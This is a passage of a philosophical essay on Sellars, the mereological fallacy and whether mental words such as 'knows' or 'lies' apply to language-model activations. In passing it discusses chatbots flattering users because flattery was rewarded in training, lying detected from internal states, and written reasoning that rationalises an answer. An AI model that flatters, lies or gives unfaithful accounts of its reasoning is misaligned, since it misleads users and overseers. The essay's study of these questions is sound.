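Tripodi argues that the story fails at the last step. Suppose Jones has trained Dick to report the thought that the sun is rising. That training would not help Dick report the thought that the carpet is green. He would need new training for every thought, whereas other people can report a thought the first time they have it.

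Tripodi also asks what entitles Dick to his reports. Dick can say that his training has made him reliable and that Jones's theory is a good one, but both claims rest on observations of behaviour. He no longer reasons his way to his reports, but if challenged, he would have to cite behavioural evidence. Most people asked how they know what they are thinking would not cite their behaviour. Tripodi concludes that Dick has learned to respond to his thoughts but does not know them the way other people know theirs.

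The first criticism assumes that Dick learns each report separately. He might instead learn a general habit of putting "I am thinking that" in front of whatever he would otherwise have said, which would work for thoughts about the carpet as well as thoughts about the sun. The second criticism is harder to answer because it depends on whether a reliable response from someone who understands the concept can count as knowledge without a supporting argument.

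Rosenthal defends Sellars by attacking the main alternative, that people learn what thoughts are by having conscious ones. He argues that to be aware of a thought as a thought about rain, someone must already have the concepts of a thought and of its content. People can use those concepts in being conscious of a thought, but there is no good explanation of how consciousness could supply them. Someone who had learned about thoughts only from their own case would also have trouble recognising that other people's thoughts are the same kind of thing. Jones's theory provides one set of concepts for both their own thoughts and other people's. Thoughts could also be posited by a theory first and accessed directly later, just as biologists posited genes to explain inheritance and later saw them under microscopes.

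Rosenthal goes further than Sellars in explaining what Dick's new ability is. A report of a thought is itself speech, so by Jones's theory it expresses a second thought, one about the first. Rosenthal holds that having this second thought without any apparent inference makes the first one conscious. He admits that it isn't obvious why practice in applying the theory from the outside should lead to such direct awareness, and he offers his own explanation.

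Sellars's argument is weaker against the possibility that the concept of a thought is innate. He says that, without independent support, this is only a colourful way of admitting that one has no explanation. But Tripodi cites the psychologist Paul Bloom's work on word learning in fourteen-month-olds, which indicates that learning even simple words requires social and conceptual abilities that psychologists sometimes call a theory of mind. Real children may therefore never be in the position of the people in the myth. Tripodi thinks the myth survives, because a child's grasp of other minds could be tacit and the myth only has to be possible. That seems right if the myth is about how the concept of a thought depends on the concept of meaning. But Rosenthal also reads Sellars as describing how early humans actually developed, and the evidence about children is a problem for that reading.

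### The researcher in Jones's position

Suppose someone asks a language model for the capital of the country where the Taj Mahal stands. When the model writes out its steps, it writes that the Taj Mahal is in India and that the capital of India is New Delhi. When it has to answer immediately, it writes only "New Delhi". A researcher proposes that in the second case something inside the model played the same role as the missing sentence about India. The table uses "template" in place of Sellars's word "model" to avoid confusion with the language model.

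| Part of the story | Jones | The researcher |
|---|---|---|
| What needs explaining | People act intelligently without speaking. | The model answers correctly without writing out its steps. |
| Template | "Here is an edible object", said aloud | "The Taj Mahal is in India", written out |
| Posit | An inner episode that means the same | An activation that means the same |
| Commentary | No tongue moves and there is no sound. | The activation is a list of numbers and need not contain words in any order. |
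| Trained report | Dick says what he is thinking without observing his behaviour. | The model says what it is representing without inferring it from the text. |

The researcher's most obvious advantage over Jones is being able to look inside. If there is an activation that stands for India, the researcher can replace it with the corresponding one from a question about the Eiffel Tower and see whether the answer changes to "Paris". Jones had no such test, but he had a reason for every posit because he started with behaviour and asked what could explain it. Researchers who use a sparse autoencoder often work in the other direction, from a unit to something it might stand for. They have reason to label a unit that is active on text about India, but it isn't a posit like Jones's until it helps to explain something the model does.

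Sellars would not have regarded the network's arithmetic as competing with such an explanation, even though the arithmetic already determines the output. He likewise did not think that an account of nerves would compete with a theory of behaviour. But the posit still has to be useful. Calling an activation a representation of India adds very little if the activation accounts for the answer to only one prompt. The label is more useful if the same activation also accounts for the model's answers about the currency and languages of the country where the Taj Mahal stands, because it then points to something that would not be obvious from three separate calculations.

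The model's words are a less secure template for the researcher than human speech is for Jones. Tripodi describes three kinds of move that give a word its role on Sellars's view. A speaker says "orange" on seeing something orange, draws conclusions such as "orange is lighter than red", and reaches for an orange pencil after announcing an intention to pick one up. A model that handles only text can move from sentence to sentence, but it cannot look at anything or reach for it. Models that take in images and operate tools can do some of both, so whether a model's words have the role they have for people depends partly on the model. The researcher can avoid the problem by using human speech as the template and saying that the activation does what "The Taj Mahal is in India" does for us. That is a bolder claim, because it compares an activation with the whole human use of a sentence.

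Gauker (2026) objects that Sellars models thought only on speech that people direct at themselves and neglects conversation. This matters for chatbots, which write almost everything for someone else. Suppose a chatbot calls a user's poem good because people rewarded flattery during its training. A researcher who used that remark as the template would posit an inner judgment that the poem is good, even though no such judgment may have produced the remark.

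Even if speech is a secure model for inner states, the units a researcher finds in a network may fall short of thoughts. Rosenthal points out that speakers mean something by whole sentences, and that the parts of a sentence have no such meaning of their own. By this standard, a unit for India or the Golden Gate Bridge is at best like a word. The inner states Jones posits also take an attitude from speech. A state modelled on an assertion differs from one modelled on "Let it be that the door is open", which would be a desire. The activity of a unit for India reveals no such attitude. The unit's lack of grammar matters less. Rosenthal argues that speakers can often express the same thought in sentences with different structures, so there is no reason to expect one of those structures inside the thought.

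In Sellars's terms, a footnote that disclaims human-like mechanisms is half a commentary, because it states what the analogy leaves out but not what it keeps. The analogy can leave out a lot. Jones himself leaves out sound, experience and any view about what thoughts are made of. A researcher can therefore say that an activation is about India without assuming that the network is conscious, or that it has a mind at all. But if the researcher keeps a complete proposition, an attitude towards it and a role in explaining what the model does, they have posited what Jones called a thought, and a footnote disclaiming any cognitive meaning would contradict the paper.

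The parallel between Dick and a language model is weakest where Dick is trained to report his thoughts. Dick could not say "I am thinking that p" until Jones had given him the concept. A language model learns from text by people who already describe their thoughts, so it can produce convincing sentences of this form whether or not they depend on its internal states. Developers could train it more as Jones trained Dick, by rewarding "I am thinking of India" whenever a probe detects India in the activations. The model might then learn to report the activation, or it might equally learn to infer from the words "Taj Mahal" what it is probably thinking, as Tom infers what Dick is thinking. Both would earn the same reward because both produce the right sentence. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to change the activation while keeping the question the same, as some experiments on self-report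 do, and see whether the report follows the activation or the question. Researchers could also test Tripodi's worry about the carpet by training the model to report some of its states and then asking about others it has never had to report.

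## Sellars on describing a state and placing it among reasons

In Sellars's myth, Jones ascribes thoughts to his neighbours because thoughts would explain what they do. Sellars's claim about knowledge earlier in the same essay, in section 36 of *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind*, has less to do with explanation. He writes that someone who calls a state knowledge is placing it in "the logical space of reasons" rather than describing it empirically. In that space, what matters is whether people justify their claims and can do so. If he is right, a researcher could report every measurement of an activation without saying that the model knows anything.

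### Reliable reports and known facts

Sellars reaches this claim by asking when a simple report such as "This is green" expresses knowledge. One answer is that it does so whenever the speaker has a trained tendency to say it if and only if they are looking at something green in standard conditions. H. H. Price had criticised a proposal of this kind as the "thermometer view". A thermometer also responds reliably to its surroundings, but nobody thinks it knows how warm the room is.

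Sellars argues that a report such as "This is green" expresses observational knowledge only if it has authority and the speaker recognises that authority. A reliable speaker's report has authority because other people can infer from it that something green is there. To recognise this authority, the speaker must know that their saying "This is green" is a reliable sign of green things in standard conditions, so they need concepts of reports and standard conditions as well as a concept of green. It follows that nobody can have just one piece of observational knowledge.

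This seems to start a regress. To learn that their reports are reliable, people would apparently need to have already known that the things in front of them were green. Sellars replies that they only need to know now that those things were green. An adult can use memories of saying "green" in front of green things as evidence, even if as a child they did not yet know that the things were green. For the same reason, a network's early training does not prevent it from having knowledge later.

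Many philosophers would reject the demand that speakers recognise their own authority. Reliabilists hold, roughly, that a true belief is knowledge if a reliable process produced it, so a toddler can know that a ball is green without any view about her own reliability. Sellars admits that his demand may look absurd, and defends only "something very like it". One could drop the demand and still think that "knows" evaluates a state as well as describing it.

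Sellars states the thesis more generally in section 5, where he calls it a radical mistake to think that epistemic facts can be analysed "without remainder" into non-epistemic ones. He compares this mistake to the "naturalistic fallacy" in ethics, the supposed mistake of defining "good" in terms like "pleasant". Someone who knows exactly how much pleasure an act would cause can still ask whether the act would be good. McDowell connects the two passages in *Sellars and the Space of Reasons*, where he says that to characterise a state as knowing is to claim that an epistemic fact obtains.

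### From knowledge to activations

Suppose researchers have learned all there is to learn about an activation that occurs when a model answers questions about Paris. They know which inputs produce it. A probe reads "France" off it, and they know how the output would change if they altered it. A follower of Sellars could then argue as follows:

1. To say that the model knows that Paris is in France is partly to say that it is entitled to this claim and can justify it.
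2. A list of the activation's causes, correlations and effects describes what happens and what would happen.
3. No description of this kind, however long, amounts to saying that a claim is justified.
4. So no such list amounts to saying that the model knows that Paris is in France.

Interventions don't change the conclusion. They support statements about what the output would have been if an activation had been different, and Sellars says that adding such conditionals to the analysis, however many, makes no difference.

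The argument does not show that the model lacks knowledge, because it applies equally to a geographer's brain. A neuroscientist who listed every cause and effect in that brain would not yet have said that the geographer knew where Paris was. The measurements can still be relevant. A chemist can describe how ink got onto a sheet of paper without saying that anyone signed a contract, but a court may need the chemist's evidence to decide whether somebody did. Sellars denies that talk of knowledge can be translated into talk of causes, but what a system knows may still depend on causes. It may even be that two systems with the same internals, history and surroundings always know the same things.

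Reliabilists will dispute the third premise. If being justified is the same thing as being produced by a reliable process, then a long enough description of the process amounts to saying that the claim is justified. A Sellarsian would answer that people can always ask whether they ought to trust a reliable process. Reliabilists can reply that people could once ask whether water was H₂O, even though it was. The argument about activations is therefore only as strong as Sellars's general case against such reductions.

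It is also unclear which words the argument covers. Section 36 mentions only knowing, and many beliefs are unjustified, so the argument may not cover "believes". But Sellars uses "epistemic" more broadly elsewhere. In section 7 he says the thought of a celestial city has an "epistemic character", which he equates with intentionality, and someone can think of a celestial city without knowing of one. On this broader reading, any state whose content its owner could be required to justify belongs in the space of reasons. The argument would then cover "believes" as well as "knows". Whether it would also cover "represents" depends on what Sellars thought was possible without language.

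### Awareness before language

Sellars held that all awareness of sorts, resemblances and facts is "a linguistic affair", a view he called psychological nominalism. He developed it against Locke, Berkeley and Hume, who disagreed about how people can think of triangles or colours in general but all assumed that anyone who has a sensation of crimson is thereby aware of crimson as a sort of colour.

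He brings out the difficulty with three claims that many of his contemporaries found attractive:

- Anyone who senses a red patch knows, without inference, that it is red.
- Nobody has to learn to sense a red patch.
- People do have to learn to know that something is red.

Any two of these rule out the third. Sellars gives up the claim that sensing is knowing. He says a baby can have a sensation of a red triangle without even seeming to see that something is red and triangular. By "awareness" he means here taking something to be of a certain sort or to be the case, so he isn't denying that babies are conscious.

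According to Sellars, philosophers miss this because they imagine that a child learning its first language already dimly makes out objects and colours and only needs the words for them, as they themselves would in a strange forest on a dark night. Researchers can make the same mistake with networks. If they find a direction in a network's activations that separates pictures of red things from pictures of green things, they may describe the network as already having the category *red*, because they had that category in mind when they sorted the pictures. The direction is evidence that the network responds differently to the two groups. If Sellars is right, an image classifier with no language is not aware of anything as red, however well its activations separate the pictures.

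A language model can't be ruled out as quickly, because it has at least some command of a language. But it would need more than the right associations. Sellars says that "red" is a predicate only because it behaves logically like one, and that understanding it takes a great deal of other knowledge.

### The robot that pictures its surroundings

Section 36 gives only half of Sellars's view. In section 41 of the essay he writes that, in describing and explaining the world, "science is the measure of all things". Brandom (2026) sets the two passages side by side and stresses the qualification about describing and explaining. Science can be the final authority on what exists and why it behaves as it does without being the final authority on what anyone is justified in saying. Still, giving science that authority meant that Sellars needed an account of inner states in terms a scientist could accept.

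He offered one in the 1960 essay *Being and Being Known*. *A Summary Of "Being And Being Known" by Wilfred Sellars* (shanewagoner97, 2023) describes the essay as defending an old doctrine, that the knower and the known share a structure, against the version held by followers of Thomas Aquinas, who based their belief in an immaterial intellect on that version. Sellars wanted to keep the shared structure without the immaterial intellect.

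Sellars distinguished picturing from signifying. A word signifies something by having a certain role in a language, as "Pferd" does in German. Picturing is a natural correspondence between two arrangements of things in the world. For example, the shape of the groove in a vinyl record varies systematically with the sound, though the groove doesn't look like music. A physicist can explain both the correspondence and how it came about.

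Sellars's example is a humanoid robot. It sends out radiation, detects what its surroundings reflect back, and records the results on a tape. It can later scan the tape and make calculations that guide what it does next. As it moves around, the tape comes to contain an increasingly detailed picture of the robot's surroundings. An engineer could explain all of this without using the word "know". Sellars thought the human brain pictures the world in much the same way.

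So Sellars allows us to say that a pattern on the tape pictures a flash of lightning, and that one tape is a more accurate picture than another. Whether the pattern also *means* lightning is a separate question. On his account, to say that it does is to say that it plays the role for the robot that "lightning" plays for English speakers. The robot's calculations give the pattern some of this role, but nothing in the engineer's description amounts to calling the robot justified in what it prints.

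A picture in this sense need not look like a sentence. O'Shea explains Jumblese, a language Sellars invented that has names but no separate words for properties. Writing a thing's name in italics represents the thing as red, a capital letter represents it as triangular, and black-letter type represents it as square. Two names written side by side can therefore mean the same as a whole English sentence about a red triangle and a square. A transformer may do something similar. It has no separate symbol for "is in France" to put next to one for Paris, but it can add a component to the vector at the word "Paris", somewhat as a Jumblese writer would change the typeface. Its activations could therefore picture Paris as being in France even though they lack grammar.

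For a model trained only on text, any such picture is indirect, because the model's activations correspond to patterns in what people have written, which correspond imperfectly to the world. How much this matters depends on what picturing requires. Sachs (2021), in *A Cybernetic Theory of Persons*, explains picturing in terms of feedback, in which a system acts, registers the result and adjusts. He explains signifying in terms of coordination between such systems. The robot easily qualifies as picturing on this reading. A model has such a feedback loop with the things it works on when it operates a robot or repairs a program, but it has none with Paris when it answers a single question from memory.

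### Bees, and minds without "not"

Sellars also needed a category between consciously following a rule and merely behaving regularly, which he called pattern-governed behaviour. He pointed out that if regularity were enough, thunder would be following a rule when it came after lightning. Following a rule in the full sense involves knowing or believing that the circumstances are of the kind to which the rule applies. A bee's dance is an example of pattern-governed behaviour. The bee makes each turn because dances with that overall pattern have helped bees find food, and natural selection has favoured them. The turns are therefore not accidental, even though the bee doesn't consult a rule.

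Sellars thought that children's first words are pattern-governed too. Parents know how "green" ought to be used, and they encourage the child to use it that way. The child's reports can be correct before the child knows any rule for using the word. A language model's training is similar in this respect. Developers adjust its weights because of the patterns in its output, so its sentences can be right or wrong by human standards even if it follows no rule in the full sense.

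Late in his career, Sellars turned to animals. In *Mental events* (1981), he equated the philosophy of mind with "the philosophy of representational systems" (quoted in Brandhoff 2011). According to O'Shea, Sellars distinguishes "Aristotelian" systems, which have explicit counterparts of logical words such as "not" and "all", from "Humean" systems, which work by instinct and association. An animal with a Humean system can still make what Sellars calls primitive inferences. For example, it might smell smoke and flee a fire it hasn't seen, as if it had reasoned that where there is smoke there is fire, although nothing in it corresponds to "where" or "if".

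In the same paper Sellars accepts that animals can inherit such systems, and that a creature could be aware of something as something before it had any language. This at least narrows psychological nominalism's slogan that all awareness is linguistic. But Sellars had said in 1956 that the doctrine's main point was to deny any awareness of "logical space" before language, and the later view is compatible with that. An animal can represent smoke and fire without being aware that one is a reason to believe in the other. The claim in section 36 is therefore unaffected.

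Sellars first developed his functionalism as a theory of meaning and only later explored applying it to cognitive states. Some readers suspect that this late work commits him to a form of the Myth of the Given, his name for the idea that some awareness has authority on its own, prior to everything else a person knows. Akagi defends him against this charge in *Sellars on Functionalism and Normativity*. The defence looks promising as long as an inner state doesn't justify anything merely by having content. A rat's inner map could then represent a maze badly without being a reason the rat has for turning left.

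By these standards, a network's activations could be representations even if the network knew nothing. Language models are hard to place in Sellars's scheme. Their output often contains "not" and "all", but their activations may contain nothing that corresponds to those words. The models might get from smoke to fire by association, as Hume described, and add the logical words to the sentence afterwards.

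### What his successors would say about Paris

Philosophers influenced by Sellars have tended to develop one half of his view and neglect the other. Those who start from the space of reasons are sometimes called left-wing Sellarsians, and those who start from his naturalism right-wing Sellarsians, though the labels are not political. The two groups would react differently to the sentence "This activation represents that Paris is in France".

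Robert Brandom thinks that a claim gets its content from its place in the practice of giving and asking for reasons. Anyone who claims that Paris is in France is committed to its being in Europe and may not also claim that it is in Belgium, and other speakers hold them to this. Responding reliably to something is not enough, since an iron bar responds reliably to damp by rusting but doesn't represent the damp as damp. Brandom would therefore deny that the activation has this content by itself. If the model can undertake commitments, its sentence might have the content, and the activation would then be part of what enables the model to undertake them.

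John McDowell would probably agree with this verdict, but he puts more weight on experience. For him, thinking about Paris requires a subject who is answerable to how things are and whose experience can give them reasons. Scientists may find it useful to talk as if parts of a brain or a network had contents, but McDowell would not regard such talk as literally describing thoughts about Paris.

Ruth Millikan, who explains content by function, could accept the sentence. On her view, roughly, a state represents that Paris is in France if the systems that use it were selected to use it in a way that normally succeeds only when Paris is in France. She would want to know which later layers use the activation and whether training counts as the right kind of selection.

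Paul Churchland would accept part of this account. He regarded a trained network's activations as positions on a map, which represents its subject by having a matching structure. He called this representation, but doubted that brains or networks contain much that corresponds to sentences. He might say that the network has a good map on which Paris is near Lyon, and that the clause "that Paris is in France" is our crude way of reporting it.

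Millikan agrees with Brandom and McDowell that content needs norms. A representation has to be capable of being wrong, and a list of its usual causes doesn't settle which of them are mistakes. She thinks biological functions can. A heart that stops pumping is failing to do what hearts are for, whether or not anyone holds it responsible. Brandom and McDowell think that being wrong about Paris takes a different kind of failure, one for which a thinker owes an explanation. Millikan's kind seems to be enough for the modest use of "represents" in most interpretability papers, but "knows" seems to require the other kind, at least if Sellars is right in section 36.

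### Inferentialism about language models

Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, apply Brandom's theory directly to language models and favor the view that a sentence's meaning lies in its inferential role. They find the view that a word's meaning is its distribution, or the contexts in which it occurs, too thin to explain how the models behave. They also reject the view that a sentence's meaning consists in the conditions under which it is true. They think truth for a language model is relative to its training data, so on this view the models would be producing meaningless text, which they find counterintuitive.

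They see an advantage in this. Anyone who explains meaning by speakers' intentions has to establish whether a model has intentions. They say Brandom stays faithful to Sellars's psychological nominalism and puts linguistic norms before mental content, so inferentialists can stay neutral about whether a model has mental content.

Their case against truth conditions is weak. A model trained on bad atlases might write that Paris is in Belgium, but English speakers would still understand the sentence and know it was false. It could have its ordinary truth conditions because it is an English sentence, whatever the model learned from. The theory may help someone say what a model's sentences mean, but because it is neutral, it gives them no reason to call an activation a belief or to deny that it is one.

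Arai and Tsugawa argue that language models are fundamentally "anti-representationalist", but they also write that the transformer's design allows a model to represent syntactic structures and concepts. These claims are compatible if the first is about what explains a sentence's meaning and the second is about the model's internal states. An inferentialist denies that a sentence has its meaning because it mirrors a fact, but can still accept that an internal state carries information about grammar or pictures something in Sellars's sense.

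Brandom's theory also needs norms, and Arai and Tsugawa look for them partly in reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer they prefer. They do this by minimising

$$L(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\ln \sigma\left(r_\theta(x, y_w) - r_\theta(x, y_l)\right)\right],$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the preferred answer, $y_l$ the other answer and $r_\theta$ the score the reward model gives. The function $\sigma$ turns the difference between the scores into a number between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the preferred answer's score rises above the other's. Developers then train the language model to produce answers that score well, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour.

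The only human input to this formula is which answer won, so a person who preferred an answer for its good evidence contributes the same as one who preferred it because it was flattering. That input is enough to produce pattern-governed behaviour, but preference is a poor substitute for justification. Parents also begin with little more than smiles and frowns, but they later tell the child why an answer was wrong, and eventually the child can explain such mistakes to them. If a language model has a place in the space of reasons, it is more likely to come from what the model can do in a conversation than from the ranking alone.

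### When a model gives its reasons

A model might output the sentence "Paris is in France" and, when asked how it knows, cite atlases and treaties. It might then conclude that Parisians vote in French elections, explain the mistake to a user who insists that Paris is in Belgium, and, when asked about Paris, Texas, agree that its first answer was about a different city. These responses meet a good part of what Sellars asks for in section 36. They also fit his later remark in the essay that empirical knowledge is rational because it is "a self-correcting enterprise". A model that dropped the claim as soon as the user seemed annoyed would do much worse, even if its first answer were identical.

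Kelly (2026), in *Beyond Pattern Matching*, argues that however well a model converses, it encodes patterns of reasoning without occupying "the epistemic position of a reasoner". Training compresses an enormous amount of text into the model's weights, which preserves statistical structure but loses the links between particular statements and the evidence for them. A model can write "the sample weighed 12 grams" in the same tone as a scientist reporting a measurement, even when there was no sample. Kelly therefore holds that better prediction alone cannot put a model in that position.

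Kelly accepts that the models have rich internal representations. The paper cites evidence that they represent spatial relations and the truth of factual claims, and that researchers can change what a model does by altering these representations. But a model's outputs lack a relation to evidence that would make them accountable.

The argument is strong against a model that cites a measurement nobody made, but weaker against one that says Paris is in France. Most people know that Paris is in France without being able to say where they first learned it. If asked, they would point to an atlas, and a model can do that too. A model can also acquire a new link to evidence, of the kind Kelly requires, by looking up a document, basing its answer on it and quoting the relevant line. Better prediction did not create that link, so the example does not refute Kelly's narrower claim.

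A model's stated reasons may also have had nothing to do with its answer. Kelly cites work in which a model sometimes activated a representation of the correct answer before it had written the intermediate steps, so the written reasoning may have been a rationalisation. People also rationalise. Section 36 mentions being able to justify what one says, and a justification thought of afterwards can still be a good one. But it would be a mistake to treat the written steps as a report of how the model reached its answer.

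Two demands remain. In section 35, Sellars requires speakers to recognise their own authority, and Brandom requires them to be responsible for what they claim. Researchers can test part of the first by checking whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right, and whether it can identify which of its answers are unreliable. It is harder to say what would show that a model was responsible for a claim. A model that retains nothing between conversations can be held to claims it made earlier in the same conversation, but not to those it made in previous ones. Followers of Brandom could reasonably disagree about whether that is a small commitment or none at all.

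Meeting all of these demands would reveal very little about a model's activations, because two models with quite different internals could have the same conversation about Paris. Any reasons given would also come from the model, since nobody can ask an activation for one.

To connect the two, a researcher would have to intervene, for example by changing an activation so that a probe's output switches from "France" to "Italy". If the model then places Paris in Italy when asked, but still generates arguments that Parisians elect the French president, the activation controls the wording of an answer more than a claim used in reasoning. If the model's stated reasons and conclusions change along with its answer, so that it also places the Louvre in Italy and rejects an atlas that shows Paris in France, the researcher has good evidence that the activation plays some of the role in the model's reasoning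 that "Paris is in France" plays in ours. It would still be wrong to say that the altered model knows where Paris is, because its answer is false.

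## Whether mental words can apply to a part of a system

*The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* attributes knowledge to the internal state in its title, but presumably attributes lying to the LLM, since an internal state doesn't tell anyone anything. Liars must believe that what they say is false. If Anna assures a customer that a car has never been in a crash, and only her brother knows that it has, Anna is mistaken but not lying. Similarly, the LLM hasn't lied unless it shares the knowledge that the title attributes to its internal state.

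At least four things could be the subject of a sentence like this one:

- **A feature or layer.** Azaria and Mitchell trained their classifier on activations from particular layers.
- **The network**, meaning all the weights and the computation they carry out.
- **The deployed system**, which is the network together with the software around it. This software may add instructions, save notes about users, run searches and block some answers.
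- **The character** that the text presents, such as a helpful assistant, or a pirate if the user asks for one.

Different mental words may apply to a chatbot system, the neural network inside it, and a character it plays. For example, a chatbot may remember that a user is vegetarian because the software saved a note and inserts it into every prompt. The fact is then stored in the system but not in the network's weights. If the user asks the chatbot to play a butcher who despises vegetarians, the contempt belongs to the butcher character.

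### Bennett and Hacker's objection

Neuroscientists often say that the brain believes, decides or interprets. In their 2003 book *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience*, the neuroscientist Max Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker called this the mereological fallacy, the mistake of applying to a part of an animal words that make sense only for the whole animal. The name comes from mereology, the theory of parts and wholes. Their *Reply to Professor Dennett and Professor Searle* (2006) traces the point to Aristotle, who thought it better to say that a man pities or learns with his soul than that his soul pities or learns. They don't think the whole has to be mysterious, since an aeroplane flies and its engines don't, although flying is entirely mechanical. They also accept that some such words apply to parts, since a leg can hurt.

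In *Seven misconceptions about the mereological fallacy*, Smit and Hacker call a misapplied word an illicit predication that leads people into invalid arguments. The misapplied word can't strictly be a fallacy itself, because a single word is not an argument.

The objection comes from a remark in Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* that only a human being, or something that behaves like one, can be said to see, be blind or be conscious. Bennett and Hacker extend this to neuroscience by arguing that people learn what "sees" or "is in pain" means by learning which behaviour justifies using it, so that behaviour is part of the word's meaning. On this view, a mental word makes sense only for something that could intelligibly be described as behaving in the relevant way. People can be in pain without showing it, but they are the kind of thing that could show it. A child who thinks the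 cat is under the sofa can walk over and look. No part of her brain can do that, so Bennett and Hacker regard "her prefrontal cortex believes the cat is under the sofa" as senseless, and they think no experiment could support it.

Many philosophers would reject the premise. People once recognised water by its look and taste, and chemists later found a better test for the same substance. Scientists might similarly find that the behaviour by which people first learned to apply "believes" was only a guide to something inside. Bennett and Hacker allow scientists to give words new senses. Balderas Rosas (2014), in *Homunculi, the mereological fallacy and crypto-dualism*, lists four ways to escape their charge: a derived sense, an extension by analogy, a different word that happens to sound the same, and a metaphor. Bennett and Hacker's objection therefore applies to an author who uses "knows"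 of a layer in its ordinary sense, but not to a paper that defines "knows" by a probe and keeps to that definition.

They are just as strict about "information". A scientist can work out past weather from tree rings, but in their view the tree hasn't encoded the weather, because a code requires people who have agreed on its conventions. By this standard, using a probe to read truth from a layer is like reading weather from tree rings, and saying that the layer "encodes" the truth is as bad as saying that it "knows" the truth. But a tree doesn't use its rings to time its blossoming, whereas interventions can show that later layers of a network depend on what the probe reads.

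Bennett and Hacker think it is a mistake to say that a computer remembers or calculates, but not a mereological one, because the computer isn't part of anything that does remember. They regard such talk as just a manner of speaking, as it would be with a filing cabinet or a slide rule. They say literal calculation requires a grasp of concepts and rules, which computers cannot have. The comparison with a slide rule was easier to accept in 2006, when they wrote this. A chatbot that answers questions about the cat, corrects itself and explains its mistake satisfies some of the verbal criteria for belief, which no part of a brain can do. By their test, then, a layer is a much worse candidate for belief than the system that contains it.

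### Searle's defence of the brain

John Searle replied to Bennett and Hacker that consciousness is a property of the brain. As they report his argument, the brain is part of a person's body but not part of the person, so calling it conscious cannot confuse a part with its whole. If it did, we could avoid the confusion by ascribing thought to the body instead, but nobody says "my body thinks" either. Searle also accuses them of confusing the evidence for pain with pain itself, and of ruling out the main question about vision, how processes in the brain cause conscious experience. According to *Do Brains Think?*, he demands an account of what is causally sufficient for consciousness, while Bennett and Hacker look only for what is causally necessary, and he relies on this demand when he argues that they are behaviourists.

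Bennett and Hacker answer that the brain is part of the human being, and that the human being is what thinks. They point out that if people were brains inside bodies, each of us would weigh about three pounds and be seven inches tall. They agree with Searle that pain differs from the evidence for it, and say their claim concerns only what the word means. Scientists who accept this claim can still ask which processes an animal needs in order to see.

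Searle's point about persons and bodies affects the name of the fallacy more than the argument. If a brain can't behave in the ways that give "thinks" its meaning, it hardly matters what the brain is a part of. His reply also doesn't help anyone who wants to ascribe knowledge to a layer, because his Chinese room argument concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding, and a layer runs only part of a program.

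### Dennett on people and their parts

In 1969 Daniel Dennett distinguished two levels of explanation. The personal level concerns people and their sensations and activities, and the subpersonal level concerns the workings of their parts. "She pulled her hand away because the stove hurt her" is a personal explanation. A description of the signals that ran from her skin to her muscles is subpersonal and doesn't mention pain. Explanations of a chatbot's refusal can differ in a similar way. "It refused because the request was dangerous" is about the whole system, while "a feature for dangerous requests raised the score of a refusal" is about a part.

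Dennett later used mental words at both the personal and sub-personal levels, unlike Bennett and Hacker, though his original distinction may suggest that he agreed with them. Hornsby (2000), in *Personal and sub-personal*, says that he gave up the idea that the personal level is autonomous. She recommends his original distinction and argues that mental causation is visible only at the personal level.

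In his reply to Bennett and Hacker, quoted at length in Better Movement's *Does The Brain Think?*, Dennett agrees that ascribing full belief or pain to a part of the brain would be a fallacy. He says scientists ascribe an attenuated sort of belief, without everyday connotations such as comprehension and responsibility. He considers it a surprising discovery that parts of the brain do things so much like guessing and deciding, and he thinks the vocabulary has proved useful by suggesting hypotheses to test. He admits that enthusiasm for it sometimes misleads researchers, as when they talk too freely of images in the brain.

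Dennett compares a part of a brain to a young child who "sort of" believes that her father is a doctor. Bennett and Hacker reply that the child can at least say "Daddy is a doctor" and point to his office, whereas a part of a brain can do neither. They also ask whether sort-of believing something gives the part a reason to act, or only a sort of reason for a sort of action. Dennett needs to answer this, and for a neural network he could do so case by case. For example, a researcher who says that a feature "sort of believes" the user is a child can list the effects on the network's output, such as simpler words and no jokes about alcohol. Once the list is complete, though, the mental word is mostly a convenient label for those effects.

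The dispute matters most when a person seems both to know something and not to know it. Surgeons have treated some patients with epilepsy by cutting the main connection between the two halves of the brain. If such a patient sees a picture only on the left, the left hand may pick out a matching object while the patient cannot say why. The neuroscientists Roger Sperry and Michael Gazzaniga explained this by saying that one hemisphere doesn't know what the other has seen. Bennett and Hacker object that this only redescribes the result. They think the explanation, as far as it goes, is that the surgery separated functions that normally work together.

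Azaria and Mitchell's title describes a similar split, between what can be read from a network's activations and what the network outputs. Bennett and Hacker would advise reporting both findings without attributing knowledge to anything. That advice is sound, but someone who may speak only of the whole person has to answer "in a way" when asked whether the patient knows what was in the picture, and that is no clearer than Dennett's "sort of".

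### Figdor's literalism

Carrie Figdor defends a bolder view in her 2018 book *Pieces of Mind*. Biologists write that neurons prefer certain stimuli and that plants make decisions, and she thinks they mean these verbs literally. Her argument relies on mathematical models. Psychologists may describe human decisions with equations in which evidence builds up until it reaches a threshold. If the same equations describe what a neuron does, she argues, scientists have discovered that deciding, in the same full sense, is more widespread than people thought. A neuron can't visibly hesitate as a person can, but on this view such behaviour was never essential to deciding.

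Equations of the same form can describe things as different as a weight on a spring and a simple electrical circuit. Both literally oscillate, but only the weight bounces. Figdor's view is right if "decide" is like "oscillate" and names the pattern that the equations capture, but wrong if "decide" is like "bounce" and also requires having that pattern in a particular way, as an agent with something at stake would. We cannot tell which kind of word "decide" is from how well the equations fit the data.

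The word "brain" can also be read as figurative, standing for the whole person as "hands" stands for sailors in "all hands on deck". Francis Crick wrote that what people see is "what your brain believes is there", but his evidence was what people report seeing, so he may have used "brain" to mean the person. Read the same way, Azaria and Mitchell's title means that an LLM knows when it is lying, so the whole model does both the knowing and the lying. The evidence must then be about the whole model too, and a classifier that reads one layer doesn't by itself show what the whole model knows.

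### How a regress ends in arithmetic

If we explain sight by saying that the eye sends a picture to the brain, where a little man looks at it, we still have to explain how the little man sees. Putting an even smaller man inside his head only postpones the problem. Anthony Kenny named this the homunculus fallacy in 1971. Dennett thinks an explanation can safely use little men as long as each is less capable than the system he helps to explain. Researchers divide the system into parts that each do some of its job, then divide those parts again, until they reach agents "so stupid that they can be replaced by a machine".

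The acronym circuit that Ameisen and colleagues traced is a good test case. The model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG".

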